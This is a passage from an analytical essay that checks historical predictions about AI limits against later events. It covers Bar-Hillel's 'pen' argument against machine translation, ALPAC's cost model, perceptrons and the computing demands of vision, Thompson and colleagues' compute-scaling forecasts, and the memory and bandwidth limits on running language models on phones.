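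Two years later, in *Machine Translation* (1953), Bar-Hillel put a number on the requirement. Accurate automatic translation would take trillions of bits of storage, or programs that learned, or some combination of the two. Even one trillion bits was about 14 million times the memory of the IBM 701. (A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which is now ordinary storage for a phone.)

He thought engineers could manage the storage for a full German dictionary, which would need hundreds of millions of bits and a look-up time of tenths of a second. He warned against settling for a small dictionary. Ten thousand well-chosen words would cover more than 90% of an average text, but the missing words would be the rare ones, which carry the most information and are the hardest to guess. Until machines improved, he recommended having the machine make a rough version and a "post-editor", who need not know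 the original language well, turn it into readable text.

### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel had hardened his position by 1959, when his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* called fully automatic, high-quality translation an unreasonable aim. A year later he tried to prove it. His standard was the work of a qualified human translator, not perfection.

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) bases its proof on a four-sentence story in which little John looks for his toy box, finds it, and is very happy. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader picks the enclosure without noticing the choice, because they know, without the story mentioning size, that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing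 pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make this choice, except through an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

Weaver proposed looking at more of the text. Bar-Hillel replied that a machine could read the whole paragraph, or the whole book, and still fail, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Weaver's claim was true of intelligent readers, and he had assumed without saying so that it was also true of machines.

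Another remedy was to look for related words nearby. A program might learn that "pen" near "inkstand" means the writing tool. It would then correctly translate "pen" into French as *plume* in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly do the same in "The inkstand was in the pen".

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that somebody should give the machine the missing knowledge. He wrote that this would require a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and he thought the idea hardly worth discussing. People know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them. A machine might conceivably do the same, but nobody had seriously proposed how it would draw the right inferences at the right moments.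 Macklovitch (1995) later made the same point about the pen, arguing that the machine needs to know typical sizes and also to reason about what follows when one object is inside another.

Bar-Hillel's conclusion did not depend much on how often such sentences occur. He had no figures, and was ready to believe that some scientific articles contained no such sentences. As long as they turned up sometimes, a translation service that promised human quality would have to employ a person to check everything.

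He also warned that partial success was misleading. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings, counting every combination of dictionary meanings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 81 (3^4) combinations remain. The program seems to have done over 99% of the work, but it has not made the four hardest choices. He expected the last fifth of the task to take many times the effort of the first four-fifths, and a few per cent to be impossible.

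The demonstration combines a claim about what translation requires with a claim about how a machine could get it. The first is convincing, and I know of no good reply to it. The second assumes that a machine gains knowledge only when people write down the facts and the rules for using them. Bar-Hillel allowed for another route in 1953 but no longer did by 1962. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) called speculation about using learning machines for translation premature at best. He wrote that, whatever the progress in hardware and programming, automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. His argument had originally been about storage, but it was now about knowledge, and he no longer expected it to lapse.

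### What ALPAC counted

The same article also argued on economic grounds against machine translations that were slower to read. A human translator took up to two hours to translate a page of Russian science and charged about £2. If a machine translation cost the same and took a minute, but a hundred scientists each needed twelve minutes to read it instead of six, the readers would lose ten hours to save the translator two.

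A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences soon did this calculation with real prices. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964 to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on whether to keep funding translation research. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), compared ways of translating 11 million words of Russian a year, enough for a hypothetical agency with fifty analysts.

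| Method | Quality, as ALPAC judged it | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | good | $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office using part-time translators | fair | $240,000 |
| Machine output that an editor corrects | fair | $400,000 |
| Raw machine output | unsatisfactory | a little over $80,000 |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | excellent | $310,000 |

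An experiment by John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, supported the judgement of raw output. He used three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book. Eighteen students who knew no Russian each rated 144 sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones.

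ALPAC then asked when the cheap, bad version would save money. Its formula for the saving per thousand words was

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs for the two versions. With human translation at $21.60, machine translation at $7.63, readers at $10 an hour and an extra 0.08 hours of reading, the machine saves $13.97 and then loses 80 cents for every reader. It stops paying at the eighteenth reader. One agency sent most of its translations out in 175 copies, at which point the loss is about $126 per thousand words.

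The result depends heavily on the reading times. ALPAC assumed, from Carroll's data, that raw output took twice as long to read. It also cited a test in which readers of raw output in physics were only 21% slower, although they understood 29% less. With a 21% slowdown, the break-even point moves from 17 readers to 83. ALPAC also assumed that each of the 175 copies had one reader. If half of them went unread, the two methods would have cost about the same. But the formula leaves out the harm from misunderstanding, so I think ALPAC was right to reject the raw output of the time.

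ALPAC found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It did not call the goal impossible, and it printed the view of Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT. Yngve agreed that the existing systems were useless without editing. He was convinced that automatic translation would come once people had basic knowledge that nobody yet had, but when that would happen was "anybody's guess."

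The historian John Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years and persuaded the public that the field was hopeless. He faults the committee for considering only the government's need to read Russian, and for judging the technology partly by two systems that were still prototypes. But several projects had ended before the report appeared, including Harvard's in 1964, and others continued into the 1970s. Hutchins also accepts that the translations were poor and that the spending was hard to justify. The committee put that spending at $20 million over ten years, but he thinks $12–13 million is closer for translation itself.

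### How the knowledge got in

When research revived in the 1980s, much of it still relied on hand-written rules, and some groups also tried to write down encyclopedic knowledge. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* traces the later move from such systems to ones based on large collections of text.

The statistical systems that spread from about 1990 learned from documents that people had already translated, such as the proceedings of bilingual parliaments. To translate an English sentence e into French, the classic version looks for the French sentence f that maximises

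P(f) × P(e | f)

The program estimates both factors without being told what any word means. It estimates the first, how likely f is as a piece of French, by counting short sequences of words in French text. It estimates the second, how likely a translator would be to turn f into e, from the translated documents.

Such a program could get Bar-Hillel's sentence right for a bad reason. The French for a playpen is *parc*, which usually corresponds to the English "park". Suppose that *plume* becomes "pen" half the time and *parc* only one time in a hundred. The program will then choose *parc* if the French counts make "was in the *parc*" more than fifty times as likely as "was in the *plume*", which is plausible. But a program that counts three-word sequences does not connect the last noun with the first, so it would choose *parc* just as readily for "The ink was in the pen". Bar-Hillel had predicted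 that an arbitrary rule like this would fail on the next example, and he was not refuted when statistical systems became useful to millions of people.

Neural networks removed that restriction. A neural translation system takes in all the words of a sentence, and later systems take in a whole document. Training adjusts the system's parameters until its output resembles human translations. Large language models also learn from ordinary text, by predicting the next word. Text often mentions toys in playpens, ink in pens and things that do not fit into other things. A network predicts better if it has learned such regularities, so its parameters come to store this knowledge as a by-product of training. The network also does not need a list of every fact about the eight chairs, because it computes an answer when a question requires one.

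The 1953 estimate looks good given the size of these models. The programme of the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation, *WMT26*, lists a system from the Russian company Yandex with 235 billion parameters, which its developers also used to train a smaller one with 8 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the large model needs 3.8 trillion bits and the small one 0.13 trillion. Bar-Hillel had called for trillions of bits, learning, or a combination of the two, and the combination worked. Hardware therefore mattered more than he allowed in 1962, since nobody could have trained or stored such a network on the machines of the time.

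### How good the translations are now

Testing a current model on the pen sentence would prove little. Linguists have been publishing it, with the answer and an explanation, for more than sixty years, so it is very probably in the training data of a model trained on a large share of the world's text. Unfamiliar documents make a better test. For the yearly WMT conference, research groups and companies translate the same new texts, and the organisers compare the results.

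The 2024 organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), said in the title of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that large language models had arrived but had not solved translation. The next round covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems, and people judged the output for half of the pairs on four or five kinds of text. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) called for an end to easy test sets, on which good systems are hard to tell apart.

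Some of the 2026 entries came from people. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, ranked all the entries with an automatic scoring program. Human translators working from scratch ranked between 8th and 20th in the seven language pairs they entered, with an average rank of 13.3. Leading AI systems, including GPT-5.5, were consistently near the top, and small open-weight models were near the bottom. People who corrected a machine's draft had the best average rank, 1.3. Bar-Hillel had recommended this partnership in 1951.

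A program's scores are weaker evidence than human judgement. The ranking may show that polished translations beat first drafts, but a scoring program might also favour corrected drafts because they resemble machine output. Kim and colleagues write that only human judges can settle why the two human entries scored so differently. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also reports that machine translations now surpass the human reference translations on measures of accuracy. It adds that accuracy is only part of quality and that different scoring methods rank the systems in contradictory orders, so whether a machine is "better than a human translator" depends partly on which qualities the judge measures.

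People keep a clearer advantage over machines where there is little text to learn from. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced several new target languages, including Northern Sámi and two small languages of northern Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. For these languages, some researchers have gone back to writing knowledge down. According to *WMT26*, Flammie Pirinen built a Northern Sámi system by combining existing dictionaries and adapting grammatical rules, and two other researchers supplied a language model with a dictionary for Belarusian. Machine translation did without an encyclopedia by learning from an enormous amount of text, which most of the world's languages do not have.

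The same programme lists tests that researchers designed around suspected weaknesses in well-supported languages. They cover legal terms that differ between German-speaking countries, the vocabulary of Korean games, and models that invent content or refuse to translate a text. Yusuf Öztop's test uses Turkish, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she", to check whether systems choose the English pronoun by assuming that certain jobs belong to men. Such an error is nearly the reverse of Bar-Hillel's problem, because general knowledge the system has absorbed from text leads it to the wrong word.

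On the three-part score, the limit was real. Translation does need knowledge of the world, and nobody managed to write enough of it by hand. For well over half a century, the limit also blocked the capability Bar-Hillel described, automatic translation as good as a qualified person's, though rougher translation became useful long before that. He never named a year. His 1951 forecast, which covered only the foreseeable future, was correct, but his 1962 "never" was wrong. By then he had learned a great deal more about language, but he had also stopped considering machine learning as a way past the limit.

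## Was computer vision blocked by the cost of computing?

Bar-Hillel gave up on learning machines while other researchers were already building them. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began simulating a machine that learned from examples to tell pictures apart, so computer vision had a way to get knowledge into a machine almost from the beginning. It lacked computing power, as Rosenblatt pointed out, and his warning remained true for about fifty years. In 2020 a group led by Neil Thompson at MIT warned that the same shortage was returning and estimated its cost.

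### A network too large to simulate

Rosenblatt's perceptron was an early neural network. It applies many small tests to a picture, each using a few points. It multiplies each result by a number called a weight and adds up the products. If the total is above a threshold, the perceptron outputs yes. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. Rosenblatt's *Perceptron Simulation Experiments* (1960) described simulating perceptrons on an IBM 704 mainframe.

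The number of connections grows faster than the number of units they join. Linking each of 1,000 units to each of 1,000 others takes a million connections, and doubling both groups raises that to four million. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) quotes Rosenblatt's conclusion that as connections increase, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive". His conclusion does not cover machines that handle many connections at once, because he limited it to conventional computers.

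Minsky and Papert (1969) raised a different objection in *Perceptrons*. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot do some simple tasks, however fast it runs. Suppose it should answer yes only when exactly one of two lights is on. It adds the weights of the lights that are on, a and b, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold t. With both lights off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t cannot be below 0. With one light on, the answer must be yes, so a and b must each be above t. But then a + b is above 2t, and therefore above t, so the perceptron also answers yes when both lights are on.

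The same reasoning applies to deciding whether a drawing is all in one piece, a task that matters more in vision. Suppose each test covers only a small patch. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves them separate. No test covers both ends, so the perceptron adds up two changes that each count towards "joined" and wrongly classifies the figure with both ends changed as joined.

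This proof does not apply to tests that cover more of the picture, but those tests need too many resources. Minsky and Papert showed that on a grid of 100 by 100 points, each test would have to cover many hundreds of points. There are so many possible tests of that size that a random selection would be very unlikely to include the right ones. Some tasks would require more tests than anyone could physically build. The book also reported that larger perceptrons and longer runs had seldom helped much with harder tasks.

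Minsky and Papert were right about the method they analysed. Their results don't cover networks with more layers, and Thompson and colleagues say the book itself mentioned longer chains of intermediate units as a way round the difficulty. They also say that researchers abandoned much of this work because computers were too slow. But according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, another reason was that nobody in the 1960s knew how to train a deep network efficiently, because changing a parameter in the middle affected the output in ways that were hard to predict.

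Both obstacles were real, and later events help to separate them. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, which largely supplied the missing method. It works backwards from the last layer to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. By the mid-1990s, networks built by Yann LeCun at Bell Labs were reading handwritten cheques, at one point more than a tenth of those deposited in the United States. The networks still failed on larger and more complex images, and many researchers concluded that deep networks were too hard to train. The method changed little over the next two decades, so the remaining obstacle must have been mostly something other than the method.

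In the foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) judged that computer vision needed far more computing than 1960s technology could supply. By 2017 the evidence for this was strong.

### How much computing vision takes

In 1976, Moravec estimated that human vision was equivalent to the computing power of about 100,000 PDP-10s. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) lists what vision programs had managed on real computers at each speed, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

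| Computer speed | What a vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | follow a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | follow a complicated grey patch, as in guided missiles and early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | build a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last entry is extrapolated from programs that took about an hour to find objects in clutter on 10-MIPS machines. A computer a thousand times faster would do the same in under four seconds. The hour-long runs were the kind of slow demonstration that McCarthy demanded in 1976.

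Moravec compared computers with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS. His figure for the instructions needed at each point had hardly changed in two decades, since a PDP-10 had needed 160 seconds to process a million points, or roughly 160 instructions a point. The estimate for the brain is much less certain than the one for the retina, because it assumes that all nerve tissue does about the same amount of useful work per unit of volume.

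Moravec also noticed that faster computers changed how programs were developed. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were efficient and hand-crafted. At 100 MIPS, programs weighed so many possibilities that a learning procedure could set their parameters better than a programmer could. Programs that read printed text made this change between the late 1980s and the 1990s. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into every robot.

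### What changed in 2012

Thompson and colleagues estimated that hardware improved about 50,000-fold by one measure between Rosenblatt's time and the late 2000s. In a later magazine article, they put the gain at about 10 million-fold. Even so, researchers in 2009 called deep networks too slow for large-scale use.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) supplied the computing power that computer vision needed. These chips contain hundreds of small processors that work at the same time, which suits video games because each can draw a different part of the screen. They also suit backpropagation, because its calculations split into many small pieces. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for other work. Investors disliked the expense, and downloads of CUDA fell for three years after 2009. People who played video games paid for much of the computing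 power, which Moravec had once expected an AI programme on the scale of Apollo to fund.

The other new resource was data. As a student, Fei-Fei Li had built a collection of 9,000 labelled pictures. At Princeton, she wanted to build one that covered nearly every kind of object. A mentor told her that she had taken the idea much too far. Her group calculated that student helpers would need more than 18 years to select and label the pictures. Hiring people online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service for small tasks, cut this to two years. The result, ImageNet, had 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories.

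From 2010 Li ran a yearly contest on a smaller set, with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Programs could guess five categories for each test picture, and the top-5 error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The 2010 winner used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 28.2%, and the 2011 winner was only slightly better. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a neural network trained on two GPUs for five to six days. Its error rate was 16.4%.

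AlexNet was similar in design to the networks LeCun built in the 1990s and differed mainly in size. Understanding AI reports that a network LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had 60 million. This is good evidence that a lack of resources had held the idea back, though not only a lack of computing. In the 1990s nobody had enough labelled pictures to train a network that large, and collecting them would have been very expensive.

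Estimates of how much GPUs sped up training range from more than 35-fold by 2012 (Thompson and colleagues) to hundreds of times (Understanding AI). At 35-fold, ordinary processors would have needed about six months to train AlexNet. A determined group could have waited that long for one run, but hardly for the dozens of trial runs it takes to develop a network.

AlexNet also helps settle the disagreement between Moravec and McCarthy. It needs about 1.4 billion operations to recognise one picture, which would take a PDP-10 about 24 minutes at a generous million operations a second. McCarthy was therefore right that a slow computer could recognise pictures slowly if given the right program. But training AlexNet took 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures, and each picture takes about three times as much work in training as in use, so training would have taken a PDP-10 roughly 15,000 years.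 The 60 million parameters would also have filled the largest memory a PDP-10 could address more than 200 times over.

Nobody could have written 60 million parameters by hand, so a laboratory in 1976 could not have produced the program just by thinking harder. McCarthy had conceded in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in power, even if the increase was not strictly necessary.

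Moravec's own estimate holds up reasonably well. At ten pictures a second, the rate he assumed for the eye, AlexNet would need about 14,000 MIPS, a seventh of what 100,000 PDP-10s could do. The comparison favors AlexNet, which processed far smaller pictures than he had in mind and only named the main object, while human vision also judges distance, movement and much else.

Rosenblatt's argument was a good prediction. The limit was real and blocked the recognition of ordinary photographs for 52 years, although narrower tasks such as reading cheques became possible sooner. He didn't say when the limit would end. It ended mainly because hardware improved, with help from backpropagation and ImageNet. The decisive hardware was not the kind of conventional digital computer he had written about.

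### From the fourth power to the ninth

After 2012 the computing used to train leading AI systems grew about tenfold a year. Most of the increase came from spending more money to run more chips for longer, rather than from better chips. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs in under a week. In 2019 training Noisy Student, then the best system on ImageNet, took about 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips six days.

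Thompson and colleagues asked how long this could continue. They began with a theoretical minimum, where performance means one divided by the error, so that halving the error doubles the performance. To improve performance by a factor k:

- The error of a statistical estimate falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. A k-fold improvement therefore needs k² times as many examples.
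- Deep networks work best with more parameters than examples (Noisy Student had 480 million parameters and 1.2 million labelled pictures). If the number of parameters grows in step with the examples, it also grows by k².
- Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it grows by k² × k² = k⁴.

By this rule, halving the error takes 16 times the compute. The second step is most open to doubt, since a smaller rise in parameters would give a lower exponent. For example, if the parameters grew only with the square root of the number of examples, compute would grow as k³.

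Thompson and colleagues use a simulation to show why a method that needs so much computing can still be worth using. In the simulation, 10 of 1,000 variables affect the result. A model given only those 10 needs 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A model given all 1,000 needs 1,500 observations, or 175 if it is penalized for using many variables. A third model, for which an expert has picked nine of the right variables and one wrong one, improves quickly and then stops. With enough data, the model given all 1,000 variables becomes more accurate than the expert's. Hand-written rules for Go and translation had the same problem as the expert's model, because the experts who wrote them had left things out.

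The group then collected 1,058 research papers to see how compute had grown in practice. Few reported enough detail, so the main ImageNet analysis rests on 51 networks. It measures the computing needed to pass one picture through a network, not to train it. Compute grew as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from the 7th to the 14th power. At the ninth power, halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times the compute. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), an article for a wider audience, gives the example of NASNet-A, a 2018 network that had half of AlexNet's error rate and used more than 1,000 times as much computing. Better hardware supplied only a sixfold gain, so the rest came from using more processors or running them for longer.

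### A hundred billion dollars for 5% error

By 2020 the lowest top-1 error rate on ImageNet, which counts only a program's first guess, was 11.5%. The contest's original measure, top-5 error, is much less strict, and Noisy Student scored 1.3% on it. If the trend in error rates continued, the top-1 rate would reach 5% by 2025. Thompson and colleagues estimated that training a system that accurate would take 10²⁸ FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

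The projection of $100 billion comes from a separate fit to the hardware that laboratories reported using, which gave an exponent of about 14. The ninth power would give about $1.8 billion. Going from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, 2.3⁹ is about 1,800, and the 2020 paper puts the existing system at about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million, rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Increase in compute | Training compute | Cost |
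|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | theoretical minimum | 28-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $28 million |
| 7 | low end of the measured range | 340-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $340 million |
| 9 | best fit to compute per picture | 1,800-fold | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $1.8 billion |
| 14 | fit to reported hardware use | 116,000-fold | 10²⁸ FLOP | $116 billion |

The fit to hardware use is arguably the better one, since it measures training and the other does not. But it rests on only 13 systems, and the systems of 2020 were too few and too similar to show what a much better one would cost. Moving the fit's slope by one standard error in either direction gives costs ranging from about $10 billion to about $17 trillion. An exponential curve fitted the data nearly as well and put the cost of 5% error at $10¹⁹, a hundred million times the published forecast.

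The projection also held prices and methods constant. It used the cost of computing on existing hardware and left out the group's own estimate that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, five years of better algorithms would be worth about a 46-fold increase, which would cut the $1.8 billion figure to about $40 million and the $116 billion figure to $2.5 billion. Thompson and colleagues were wary of relying on such gains, because better algorithms may do more to make existing performance cheaper than to improve the best performance.

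A rise from 10²³ to 10²⁸ FLOP in five years is a tenfold increase every year, the same rate as from 2012 to 2019. Staying on trend therefore meant spending ten times as much each year until one image-recognition system cost $100 billion. Thompson and colleagues wrote that extrapolating so far would be unreasonable if they believed researchers would follow the trend to the end, but that they did not believe this. They expected researchers either to find more efficient methods or to see progress languish.

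Computing costs were already affecting decisions about AI systems. Thompson and colleagues report that OpenAI found a mistake in its language model GPT-3 after spending more than $4 million to train it, but did not fix it because retraining cost too much. DeepMind avoided trying several designs for one part of its StarCraft-playing system for the same reason. Cost also led a large European supermarket chain to give up a network that had markedly improved its sales forecasts.

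Some researchers thought the warning came too early. In a discussion that AIhub (2021) published the following month, Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University called the article "way too premature" and expected costs to fall as people learned to make networks smaller. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University said the field was in a temporary period of brute force because nobody yet understood why large networks worked. He said he would be amazed if laboratories were still spending so much in ten years, which would be 2031. Dietterich misread the article when he complained that it dismissed specialised AI chips as unused. It said that such chips were widely used and that more exotic hardware, such as optical and quantum computers, had yet to have much effect.

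### What the targets measured

A power law implies that enough computing can push the error arbitrarily close to zero, which cannot be right for a test labelled by people. If 3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, a perfect recogniser would have an error rate of about 3%, and a program could get below that only by learning to repeat the labellers' mistakes. The 2020 paper also gives a target of 1% error for ImageNet, at a cost of $10²⁰, and at that level label quality matters as much as the price of computing.

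A low error rate on ImageNet also doesn't guarantee good vision. Thompson and colleagues cite experiments in which accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on new pictures chosen to resemble the old ones, and by 45% on pictures without the usual angles and poses. A laboratory could spend heavily on the last few points of the test and improve little on other pictures.

The other targets have similar problems. In MS COCO, a test of object detection, a system draws a box around each object. The score averages the results as the required overlap with the correct box rises from 50% to 95%. The best system in 2020 scored 53.3, which the paper treats as an error of 46.7%. With only a 50% overlap required, the same system scored 71.9. The paper projects a cost of $10¹⁵ to reduce the 46.7% error to 30%. This follows from an exponent of around 50, at which cutting the error by a tenth takes nearly 200 times the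 compute. Much of the projected spending would go toward placing the edges of boxes more precisely.

On SQuAD 1.1, which tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, the best system already made fewer errors than people, with an error rate of 4.6% against 8.8%. The projected cost of reaching 2% was only about $10 million, little more than twice what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Money was therefore never much of an obstacle to that target, but researchers had little reason to pursue it because the best system already outscored people.

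Translation is the clearest case for comparing the projections with what happened later. The paper used a 2014 English-to-French test, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. It treated the best result as an error of 54.4% and projected that reducing this to 30% would cost $10¹⁵, several times the yearly output of the world economy. Thompson and colleagues note that even a human translator may not get a perfect score, since two good translations often use different words. The field moved on to other tests instead of paying for a better score on this one, and the systems of 2026 reached their quality for less than the projected sum.

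On the three-part score, the limit that Thompson and colleagues described was real, because better results had depended on more computing and the cost was already stopping some projects. Its size was very uncertain, and it did not block good translation. The ImageNet forecast can't be scored in years, because errors would reach 5% in 2025 only if researchers stayed on a path that the forecasters expected them to leave. The group actually predicted that either methods would become more efficient or progress would slow, which could hardly have been wrong. Their testable claim was the cost of staying on the old path, which their own exponents put anywhere from $28 million to more than $100 billion.

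## Did large language models have to stay in data centres?

The warnings about computer vision were mostly about the cost of training. With large language models, people also doubted whether a finished model could run on a phone or laptop, because writing even one sentence seemed to take far more memory than those devices have.

Speech recognition had already moved from data centres to phones. When Apple launched its voice assistant Siri in 2011, phones sent the recordings to Apple's servers. In March 2019 Google's speech engineers explained that their own recogniser had needed a connection because it searched a graph of possible word sequences that took up nearly 2 GB, too much to put on a phone easily. They had just replaced it with an 80 MB neural network that ran on the phone and did not need such a graph.

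OpenAI made a similar argument about language models in June 2020, when it offered GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, only through its own servers. One of its reasons was that such large models were too expensive for most organisations other than big companies to run. Like Google's engineers, OpenAI was describing the present and gave no date. I know of no signed forecast about phones comparable to Hut's forecast of a hundred years for Go, though someone may have made one.

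Recollections of what people thought possible are a poor substitute for records from the time. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that its small model Phi-3-mini was running on an iPhone. Yet the investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote in April 2026 that two years earlier "the idea of useful AI on your phone was fantastical".

### Memory and speed

A device normally holds all of a model's parameters in memory while the model runs. The space they take is

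memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

GPT-3 takes 350 GB of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 3.5 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter. A 12 GB iPhone has about 6 GB available for a model, because the operating system and other apps need memory too, according to *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), a launch post by PrismML, a company that compresses models. Some of that 6 GB goes to a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, and the cache grows with the conversation.

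The second limit is speed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, as *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) explains, the device has to move the parameters and the cache from memory to the processor. This sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver each second. The iPhone 18 Pro's is 115.2 GB a second, according to InternetUA's *iPhone 18 Pro вдвічі швидший за iPhone 17 Pro у локальному ШІ* (2026). Leaving out the cache, a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes up 3.5 GB, can therefore generate at most 115.2 ÷ 3.5, or about 33, tokens a second. That is faster than most people read. If GPT-3 fitted on the same phone at 16 bits, each token would take about three seconds.

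A faster processor does little to raise this limit. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives round figures for a desktop or server processor, which can do about a trillion operations a second but receives only 50 GB a second from memory. To stay busy, it would have to do 20 operations on every byte. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. At half a byte per parameter, that is only four operations per byte, so the processor spends roughly four-fifths of its time waiting for data.

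Real phones generate tokens more slowly than their memory bandwidth would allow. The iPhone 17 Pro has a bandwidth of about 77 GB a second, based on the report in *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead* (Triggs, 2026) that the iPhone 18 Pro has 50% more. In tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), the small model Nanbeige4.2-3B used up to 4.0 GB of the older phone's memory. Reading all of that for each token would allow 19 tokens a second, but the model generated 14. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) also points out that a model that runs on a phone may still be impractical, because each answer drains the battery or heats the phone until it slows down.

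Engineers can work around the memory limit by leaving most of the parameters in flash storage, where the phone keeps its photos and apps, but flash is much slower than memory. *Lever* (2026) tries to recover some of the speed with speculative decoding. A small model in memory predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together, so one slow pass through its parameters can yield several tokens. The checking adds little time in a data centre, where the processors have spare capacity, but it can become the new bottleneck on a phone because the processor has much less.

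### How the requirement shrank

The 350 GB figure depends on two assumptions about methods, and both soon stopped being true. They were that each parameter needs 16 bits and that a model as good as GPT-3 needs 175 billion parameters.

Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, dealt with the first of these limits. A typical scheme divides the parameters into small groups, stores one scale accurately for each group, and rounds each parameter to one of a few steps on that scale, or 16 steps with four bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to about a quarter and raises the maximum speed about fourfold, because the phone reads fewer bytes per token.

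PrismML went much further in July 2026 with a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The original takes 54 GB at 16 bits, and a good 4-bit version takes 18 GB. PrismML reduced every parameter to either −1 or +1, with a 16-bit scale for each group of parameters. This averages 1.125 bits per parameter, which implies groups of 128, and shrinks the model to 3.9 GB. Its average score on PrismML's 15 tests fell from 85.0 to 76.1. The mathematics score fell only from 95.3 to 91.7, but the score for using other software as tools fell from 80 to 66. PrismML says tool use stayed within a few points of the original, which understates the 14-point drop.

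InternetUA reports that a developer ran this model about twice as fast on the iPhone 18 Pro as on the iPhone 17 Pro. Bandwidth rose by only 50%, so the older phone's processor was probably a bottleneck too.

Longer training dealt with the second assumption. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and trained the smallest on a trillion tokens, more than 140 per parameter. A larger model trained on fewer tokens would have scored better for the same training budget, but a smaller one takes less computation each time it is used. Meta reported that its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. At 4 bits per parameter, that version takes 6.5 GB of memory. In March 2023, less than three years after GPT-3 came out, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published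 llama.cpp, free software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a MacBook.

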